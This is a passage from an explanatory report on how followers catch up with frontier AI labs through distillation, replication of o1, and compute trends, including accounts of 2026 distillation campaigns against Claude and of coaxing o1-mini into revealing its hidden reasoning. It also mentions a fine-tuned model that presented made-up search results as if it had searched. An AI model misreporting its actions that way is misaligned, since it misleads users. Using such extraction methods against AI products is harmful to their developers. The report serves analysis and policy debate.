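| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | About 7 hours on one H100 | 50% on AIME 2024, or 57% with forced extra thinking |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human solutions and several models, including R1 | 817 | – | 57% on AIME 2024 |
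| OpenThoughts | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | – | 53% on AIME 2025 |

Sky-T1, from another Berkeley group, outscored o1-preview 43% to 40% on AIME but trailed it 57% to 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The traces had helped far more with competition mathematics than with knowledge of science, much as one would expect from the 2023 study.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. At $2 an hour, the fine-tuning run would cost about $14. To make the finished model reason for longer, they added the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, and it often went on to check its answer and correct an error. This raised its AIME score from 15 problems (50%) to 17 (57%). The headline claim that s1 beat o1-preview by up to 27% is a relative figure; the difference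 was about 12 percentage points. The starting model scored 17% in Sky-T1's tests and 27% in s1's, so small differences between these projects mean little.

Muennighoff and colleagues later made a new version, s1.1, by replacing the Gemini traces with R1's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The project then no longer depended on a closed teacher model. Google had by then begun hiding Gemini's traces, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation.

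LIMO needed even fewer examples, 817. According to the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025), LIMO's developers picked hard, varied questions and paired them with well-organised, carefully checked solutions, and the model outperformed earlier ones trained on more than 100,000 examples. *LIMO* (2025) proposes that a few examples can activate any reasoning skill, however complex, provided that pretraining supplied the necessary knowledge and the examples show good chains of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which revisits the s1 experiment, likewise calls reasoning ability "latent in pretrained weights".

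The claim about any skill goes well beyond the evidence, which comes mostly from math. The first condition is much better supported. Eight hundred solutions can't teach a model algebra and number theory, so the ability must already have been there, as it seems to have been in the experiment that trained a Qwen model with random rewards. A larger dataset still helps. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model started from the same family but learned from 800,000 examples, and it scored about 15 points higher than s1 and LIMO on AIME 2024.

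Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand controlled experiments for *OpenThoughts* to find out what makes a good set of traces. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked well. None of the methods they tried for removing wrong answers significantly improved the student. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scored lower on some of the target tests. The resulting 7B model clearly outscored the 7B model DeepSeek had distilled from R1. A small team can therefore do well with a free, open-weight teacher that is not the strongest available.

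### Whether a student can pass its teacher

The loss function is one reason to expect that a student won't surpass its teacher. KL divergence is lowest when the two agree, so it penalizes a student for answering a question better than its teacher. The student also learns only from questions someone thought to ask and answers the teacher could give.

In the figures that Epoch AI collected on R1 and its students, every student scored below R1 on every test, and the gap was wider for smaller students. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of R1, but the score fell to 55.5% at 7 billion parameters and 28.9% at 1.5 billion. Scores fell much less on the easier MATH test, from R1's 97.3% to 83.9% for the smallest student. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller could keep its teacher's full range of abilities. He also notes that OpenAI's smaller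 "mini" models often do worse on questions that depend on remembering facts.

A leading developer can limit how capable distilled models become by withholding its best model. Anthropic has not seen any distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

Students have nevertheless beaten their teachers in several circumstances, one of which is selection, where the student trains only on the teacher's correct solutions. If a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, 16 attempts will almost certainly (99.7%) produce at least one correct solution, and a student that sees only the correct ones might end up solving such problems more than 30% of the time. DeepSeek did something like this in R1's second fine-tuning stage, after which the AIME score was about four points higher. That is only about one problem, and DeepSeek had also added other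 training examples, so the gain from selection alone is uncertain. Guha and colleagues gained nothing from removing wrong answers, which is further reason for doubt. Selection can't help with a problem that the teacher never solves.

A student can also learn from several teachers that are good at different things. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* describes how DeepSeek built V4 by training a separate expert for each field with reinforcement learning, then merging the experts into one student by on-policy distillation. Nvidia used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The merged model can have a wider range of skills than any of its teachers. But the teachers were usually versions of the student's own base model that had gained their new skills through reinforcement learning, so a team without the means to train such experts can't use this route to get ahead.

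Reinforcement learning after distillation is easier for a small team to do. DeepScaleR gained about 14 points on AIME this way, though its model was still far behind R1.

The clearest case of a student model passing its teacher near the frontier comes from Microsoft. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned largely from synthetic data, much of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-4 narrowly beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (56% to 51%) and competition mathematics (80% to 75%), but it scored 3% against GPT-4o's 39% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Microsoft also did its own pretraining on about 10 trillion tokens, far more than a small team could manage.

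Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, probably around version 3.5, and credits much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. If he is right, a student did surpass a frontier teacher in general ability, but Anthropic owned both models and had the compute to keep training the student. No outside team has done the same, including the small projects above.

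### The disclosures of 2026

Large companies also distil from their rivals, on a much larger scale than s1. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and others. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described a move from collecting reasoning traces to longer pipelines that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and training on preferences. Google's threat intelligence group reported that similar attempts to copy Gemini had increased over the past year, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

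Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the most detail. The company accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered these subjects, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek made only about 150,000, some of which used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, as a reward model would.

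The reported numbers rose sharply later in the year. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at 151 million exchanges and named other companies.

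| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |

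Not every exchange in these counts became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the results. Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic has a stake in them, since it sells Claude and uses the findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

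The accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February claims, and had not replied to Fox News for *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts to*. In September the Chinese government rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

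That month the NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim so far. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies wanted the data but poor evidence of how much they gained from it. The advisory also names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and too late to have taught the original R1, which came out that January.

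Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, took a more cautious view before the advisory appeared. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* on 22 April, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but she thought this was unlikely to be the "sole—or even primary" reason they could follow so quickly. She explained that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't copy a whole model. She also pointed to other sources of progress, including Chinese innovation, stolen secrets and researchers who change employers.

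### How much the followers owe to their teachers

Nobody outside the companies has measured how much distillation improved any of the Chinese models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. Those who disagree about the effect therefore rely on indirect evidence about the amount of data, when in training distillation helps, and what the followers could do without it.

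By both main estimates, the amount of data could be large enough to matter. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, which he helped build, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as much would be a reasonable next step. Ho reckons that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Lambert dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for a developer of its size. On his own assumptions they contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, close to Ho's figure for distilling R1. That amount could make a great difference to a small team starting from an ordinary base model, though it hardly matters to DeepSeek.

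Ho tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. When he compared models distilled from R1 with ordinary models, distillation seemed to cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH. He distrusts these figures because they differ so much between tests. Evidence from wider sets of tests suggested smaller savings. Ai2's Olmo 3 matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its pipeline. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller mini version only about 56% of the time. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by several times without closing it, and that it may save more in narrow skills.

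The sharpest disagreement is over the stage of training at which distillation helps. Beren Millidge of the American company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that people have oversold distillation. He says the teacher's traces give a student a good start, but the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. R1-Zero made such gains without any traces. Lambert similarly wrote in February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), that constant distillation probably explains much of how open models keep up, but that it matters less as reinforcement learning grows. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which matches Guha and colleagues' result. He also doubts that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out early enough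 to influence Moonshot's Kimi K3, whereas the three US agencies say that it did.

This argument is strong for text used in fine-tuning, but the companies may be getting more than text. Millidge himself names varied and robust environments as one of the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build such environments and that Xiaomi used it to reconstruct programming environments from records of earlier sessions. If so, a strong teacher also helps build the environments in which the student later trains. The reports don't show how good those environments were or how much the models gained from them.

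Millidge doubts that Chinese companies would slow down much if they lost access to American models. American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for solutions written by experts, which he regards as distillation from people. China has plenty of experts too, and its companies use models instead because they are far cheaper. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes Interconnected, expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent AI companies more than giants with their own data, such as Xiaomi and ByteDance. A group of a few dozen people would be in a worse position than either kind of company, because it can't hire hundreds of experts.

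It would still have open-weight models as teachers, and American developers also use them. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron models owe much to Chinese open-weight models and that Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Distillation is normal in the industry, so the Chinese companies are unusual mainly in how they got access and how much they took.

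Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argue for taking the problem seriously, though they call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed". They argue that a distilled coding model can help its owner write training software, generate data and run experiments, so a follower that copies today's model starts work on the next one from a better position. Xu, by contrast, suggests that companies that depend on distillation to get close to the frontier may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Both effects could be real. A team could use a copied model to do original research or keep copying because that is cheaper, and the disclosures don't show which is more common.

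### A teacher that stops improving

While MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude in early 2026, Anthropic released a new model. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that relies on copying has good reason to switch quickly, because a better teacher model raises the level it can reach by copying.

If the best available teacher stayed the same, students could keep improving for a while as their developers asked it more questions, selected its answers more carefully and trained larger students. But a student would have less to learn from the teacher's text as it approached the teacher's ability, and it would have no correct solution to copy for a problem that the teacher fails on every attempt. To go further, a team would need another source of correct answers, such as human experts or reinforcement learning on problems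 that a program can check.

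## Matching a result whose recipe was kept secret

A team without a strong teacher model can still try to work out how a leading lab trained its model. OpenAI's o1 is the best recent test of this, because OpenAI published the model's scores but not its training method, and several groups wrote up their attempts to match o1.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Scores rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI left out the size of the model, the training problems, the reward rule and the update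 algorithm.

It also hid the raw reasoning traces and showed customers a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and keeping the traces in a state where it could monitor them.

This left outsiders with a score to aim at and a few hints. In January 2025, the survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* still described the engineering behind o1 as unknown. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), Lambert recalled that researchers had founding papers for pretraining and post-training but only "potentially misleading blog posts" for reasoning models.

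### The companies that matched it

DeepSeek put a preview called R1-Lite online in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview the same month. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5. The scores below come from OpenAI, from DeepSeek and from Moonshot's report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025).

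| Model | Date | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6% | 85.5% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 63.6% | 90.0% |
| o1 | Announced September 2024 | 74.4% | 94.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 50% | 90.6% |
| Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | 77.5% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% | 97.3% |

QwQ scored higher than o1-preview on both tests, but not o1. R1 and k1.5 scored higher than o1 on AIME by one or two problems out of 30, which is close to a tie. Outside mathematics, k1.5 trailed o1, scoring 62.5 to o1's 67.2 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and 70 to 77.3 on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images.

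Lambert thought OpenAI was probably still ahead with o3, which it had not yet made generally available. But it was no longer the only company selling a model like o1. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times DeepSeek's prices of $0.55 and $2.19 for R1.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all pretrained their own large models, so they already had most of what o1 required. They learned from OpenAI's announcement that one more stage of training was worthwhile.

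### The O1 Replication Journey

Eleven researchers, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began work on the day OpenAI announced o1 and published a report on their first 26 days. In *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), Qin, Li and colleagues wrote that they did not expect to equal o1 with the information and resources they had. They wanted to record their guesses and failures so that other groups would not have to repeat them.

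Qin and colleagues guessed that o1 had learned from whole explorations, including the wrong turns. To produce similar training examples, they built a tree of possible solution steps for each problem and judged the branches with a model that scores individual steps. They then turned each tree into one long text that went down some dead ends, identified the errors and finished with the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 327 of these texts scored about 8 points higher on MATH-500 than the same model trained on direct solutions. The team believed they had decoded the most crucial component of o1.

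They were partly right. R1's traces do contain false starts and corrections, but R1-Zero learned to produce them without a search tree or scores for individual steps.

Six weeks later the group switched to distilling o1-mini, as described in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI hid the model's reasoning, so the group prompted o1-mini to expand on its summaries and recovered something like the original traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a base model strong in mathematics, in two rounds. The first used olympiad problems whose solutions GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in longer steps, to get the model used to the format. The second used tens of thousands of distilled traces.

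| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% | 9,083 |
| Distilled 72B model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% | 8,016 |
| o1-mini (the teacher) | 21 of 30 | 90.0% | 9,903 |

The paper's subtitle claims that the model surpasses o1-preview, which it did by one AIME problem, but it solved eight fewer problems than its own teacher. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, also argues that the result doesn't show a student overtaking its teacher.

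The benefits outside mathematics were uneven. The group fine-tuned a general Qwen model on 10,750 of the mathematical examples, half of them translated into Chinese. Three experts rated its answers to open-ended questions 6 points higher than before on one set and 10 points higher on another. Its score on short factual questions did not improve, and it sometimes produced made-up search results as if it had used a search engine.

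Huang and colleagues used their success as an argument against the method. They warned that a student model can't go beyond its teacher, and that easy gains would draw researchers away from the harder work of finding out how reasoning models learn. Students would learn what works but not why. They feared that eventually only a few well-funded organisations would make real breakthroughs, while everyone else made small improvements by copying. R1 appeared two months later and partly supported their view, since it came from a company with its own large base model and reinforcement learning.

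They also suspected other groups of distilling o1 without saying so. To show how little outsiders could check, they gave seven replication attempts scores out of 100 for openness about data, methods and code. Their own two papers got 76 and 79. An open project called Open O1 got 33, DeepSeek's R1-Lite got 20, and Skywork o1, from the Chinese company Kunlun, got zero. Rating their own work highest is awkward, but the low scores reflect a real difficulty. *Scaling of Search and Learning* could not establish where Open O1's training examples came from, and suspected that human experts or a strong model had produced them.

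### Other small groups before R1

By December 2024, an academic group could learn from teams following OpenAI as well as from OpenAI itself. *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* (2024), a reproduction report, thanks DeepSeek and Qwen for public access to their reasoning systems. It also cites several other reproduction attempts from that autumn, including one that tried to replicate o1 for programming.

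The SimpleRL team (Zeng and colleagues) came closest to finding R1's method independently. They published their work on 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release. They say they had run many of the experiments before that release, but they don't say which ones, and their word is the only evidence. Their model also scored well below o1-preview on AIME.

Small groups were still pursuing distillation, tree search, step-by-step rewards and plain reinforcement learning. Two rival projects, rStar-Math and PRIME, had reached scores similar to SimpleRL's, but with at least 50 times as much data and extra components such as reward models. Until R1 and k1.5 came out, nobody outside the large companies could be sure that plain reinforcement learning, the simplest approach, would be enough.

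### How GPT-3 spread

There is a longer record for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examined its spread, drawing on nine case studies and exchanges with about 30 experts. OpenAI had disclosed far more about GPT-3 than it later did about o1, including the architecture and training settings, but kept the weights private.

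DeepMind trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. The first successful deliberate replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. In the meantime, other developers built nine comparable models. Cottier was 85% confident that all of them came from companies with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, or from partnerships that included such a company. As far as he knew, no university, very small company or volunteer group had built one alone.

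Compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Newer chips, up to six times more efficient, explain much of the fall in cost. A small budget was still a bigger obstacle than a small team. Cottier estimated that a typical project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. With around $10 million for compute, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done the work. With $2 million, there would have been so little room for mistakes that only the three to seven best laboratories had the people and hardware to manage.

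EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, trained GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth the size of GPT-3, on chips that a cloud company lent it for free. Cottier thinks that GPT-3's published settings saved the project about a month, while the lack of open training code delayed it by two months and the lack of a suitable dataset by four weeks. The lack of code delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only about two weeks. Cottier estimates that, across all such projects, publishing the settings saves a follower 8% of the compute. His ranges are wide, but these effects are small compared with EleutherAI's shortage of compute. Sid Black, one of EleutherAI's main contributors, told him that with more chips it could probably have replicated GPT-3, and later put the chance at 40 to 50%.

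Google and DeepMind, by contrast, had the engineers, data and chips but lacked the conviction that simply making language models larger would be worthwhile. Cottier's best guess in a companion post, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. DeepMind researcher Geoffrey Irving said the company had already started on larger models, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

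### What the knowledge of success supplies

A demonstration removes the risk that a method doesn't work at all. In an invented example, a company gives a new training method a 15% chance of working and, if it does work, gives its own researchers a 60% chance of getting it right. The project would cost $5 million and be worth $20 million if it succeeded. The expected return is 0.15 × 0.6 × $20 million = $1.8 million, so the company declines. Once a rival shows that the method works, the 15% becomes 100% and the expected return rises to $12 million, which justifies the project even though the company's researchers are no better than before. A group that can't raise the $5 million gains nothing from the news, and EleutherAI was in a similar position.

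Teams can also learn from a demonstration which methods to try. OpenAI had named reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, so its rivals could set many other ideas aside. But its hints also led some of them astray. OpenAI mentioned that o1's AIME score reached 93% when a learned scoring function chose the best of 1,000 attempts, which may have encouraged the view that o1 relied on search. Qin and colleagues built search trees, Huang and colleagues still supposed in November that o1's breakthrough lay partly in search, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* has the idea in its title. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not use search.

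### Knowledge, leaks, staff and outputs

Followers could also have learned from leaks, from people who changed employers and from o1's answers, and the evidence separates these routes poorly.

In its first attempt, the Shanghai group worked mainly from the knowledge that o1 existed and gained 8 points on MATH-500 over ordinary fine-tuning. It later used o1-mini's outputs and matched o1-preview. The outputs seem to have helped much more, but some of the difference comes from the group's move from a 7B model to a 72B one. The first attempt also had some help from OpenAI, since GPT-4 had refined parts of the search trees.

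The companies are harder to judge. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without reasoning examples, but it could still have used OpenAI's outputs elsewhere in the pipeline, as the US agencies allege. Even less is public about QwQ and R1-Lite.

Lambert also mentions a rumour that OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning directly, without first fine-tuning it on examples, the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. He concludes that recipes seldom protect a company for long, because "the motivation of a proof of concept or leaks" gets the knowledge out, but he doesn't estimate how much each contributes. Cottier tried to do this for GPT-3 and could not tell whether insider knowledge, the published paper or the excitement that followed had prompted Google and DeepMind to act. At least two people at leading laboratories told him that unpublished results do sometimes leak between companies. Knowledge that spreads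 when staff change employers is even harder to trace, since a company has no reason to publish what a new employee told colleagues.

R1 and k1.5 came out on the same day, so neither team could have read the other's paper, yet both had arrived at simple reinforcement learning without search. If the SimpleRL team's account is accurate, a third group had arrived at it too. The method was evidently not very hard to find for people who knew that something of the kind worked, though a rumour that reached all three teams would also explain the match.

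### How much secrecy would delay small teams

When a method costs little to try, secrecy would probably slow small teams but not stop them. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was cheap once it had a base model, and OpenAI's method stayed secret for only 130 days. Small groups still depended on a larger follower. Before R1, the Shanghai group had matched o1-preview on mathematics by copying, but no small group is known to have matched o1. Small groups got that capability when DeepSeek released R1's weights, which OpenAI could not prevent. If DeepSeek and the other followers had also kept their work secret, small teams would have waited longer, though SimpleRL suggests they might have found the basic method within months.

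*Drivers of large language model diffusion* calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which other developers' partial results and open tools fill the gaps a leader left. Outside Google and DeepMind, almost every GPT-3-like project that Cottier studied closely used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free training software. A leader that wanted to slow a cascade through secrecy would have to hide its tools, datasets and infrastructure as well as its weights, so delaying publication is more practical. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, and he thinks both delays slowed the spread considerably.

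Secrecy matters less for a method that is expensive to use. GPT-3's settings were public from the start, but two years later EleutherAI still lacked the chips to train a model of that size.

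## How fast followers close the gap in time and in compute

EleutherAI's volunteers could not afford to copy GPT-3 in 2022, but the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls every year as chips and methods improve. Researchers measure how quickly followers catch up by counting the months between a leader reaching a level and a follower matching it, and by estimating how fast the training compute needed for that level falls.

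### A gap in points and a gap in months

On Epoch AI's index, the gap between open-weight models and the leaders can be measured in points or in time. The vertical gap is the difference in points on a given day. The horizontal gap, or lag, is the time since the leaders reached the best open-weight model's current score.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 when the company released it on 27 January 2026. That was six points behind the leader at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2. GPT-5 had passed Kimi's score on 7 August 2025, with 150.0, so Kimi was nearly six months behind.

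The same lag can mean very different gaps in ability. A four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points at the old pace of 6 points a year, and means almost 5 at the recent pace of 14.

Scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader unless the leader is significantly better. It refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counts the open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. If Kimi K2.5 counts as level with GPT-5 on this test, its lag starts on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), and shrinks to ten weeks.

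Epoch AI made this calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. At the current pace, 8 points of progress take almost seven months, so the six-month lag fits the point gap better.

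For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of about three months (3.5, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet within five weeks of Sonnet's release. The later estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval, and Epoch AI had also changed its averaging method, so the two figures are weak evidence that the lag has grown.

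### Private tests and other clocks

Epoch AI thinks its figures may understate the gap, partly because leaders don't always release their best models and partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. The team that runs WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning programming, measured the second effect on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

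For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. It measured the lag between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. Where o1-preview crossed a threshold first and R1 followed, for example, the lag was 4.3 months. By 2026 the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. On both, it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

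The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes serve the models with faults that lower the scores. The developers of some closed models may also have seen material from two of the supposedly private tests. But the WeirdML team suspects that the gap on real work is even larger, because every developer trains its models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

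In August 2026, SemiAnalysis came to the opposite conclusion about the trend. It divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks with tools) and picked benchmarks typical of each. It then measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of the era. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months.

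SemiAnalysis interprets this as the time to catch up halving with each era. Three eras are few for a trend, and six months is not half of 8.5. It also measures only the time until a follower matches the model that opened the era, although the leaders have released better ones by then. That time can shorten while the distance to the current leader grows, which may explain part of the disagreement with the WeirdML team. SemiAnalysis concedes that its own staff prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests it chose.

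| Measurement | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Average on the ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Time to match o1-preview | From September 2024 | 8.5 months |
| Time to match Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | From late 2025 | 4.8 and 6 months |

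These gaps all run from one public release to another, so they leave out part of the leaders' head start. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4's release, so it was up to 21 months behind OpenAI's own researchers.

### Lags for small teams and single chips

The lags above are those of companies. The best open-weight models of early 2026 came from Moonshot and other Chinese developers with their own large clusters. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would take a thousand H100s about five and a half months at 40% of peak performance. A small team at the upper limit could just about complete that final run, but not the experiments before it.

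Evidence on smaller efforts is scattered. Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba runs for customers, at 35 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, which loses some quality, a model of that size takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, so a model of a size that an individual could run at home was at least ten months behind. But a large company trained Qwen 3.5 Flash, and training a model takes far more hardware than running one.

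A true one-person effort trails much further behind. Nanochat, which the researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote as a teaching project, trains a model in three hours on eight H100s. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, the model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, seven years after OpenAI trained GPT-2. Karpathy was aiming for low cost rather than the best model his hardware could train, so the seven-year gap is a poor guide to how far behind a determined small team would be.

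### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. If a level takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP one January and 10<sup>24</sup> the next, catch-up progress is tenfold. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute estimates can measure it.

Progress at the frontier is the gain in capability that better methods give the leaders for the same compute. It is harder to measure than catch-up, because nobody trains today's largest models with five-year-old methods for comparison. It can be faster or slower than catch-up. Demonstrations and distillation speed up catch-up, but extra compute may bring steeply diminishing returns at the frontier, which could make better methods more valuable there than behind it.

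The standard historical estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or by half every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a newer estimate, based on a simple relation between a model's capability *C* and its training compute *F*:

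*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures the gain from extra compute when the recipe stays the same, and *b* measures the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which came in several sizes built the same way, and got an average of 0.168. They also found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. A year of better recipes therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

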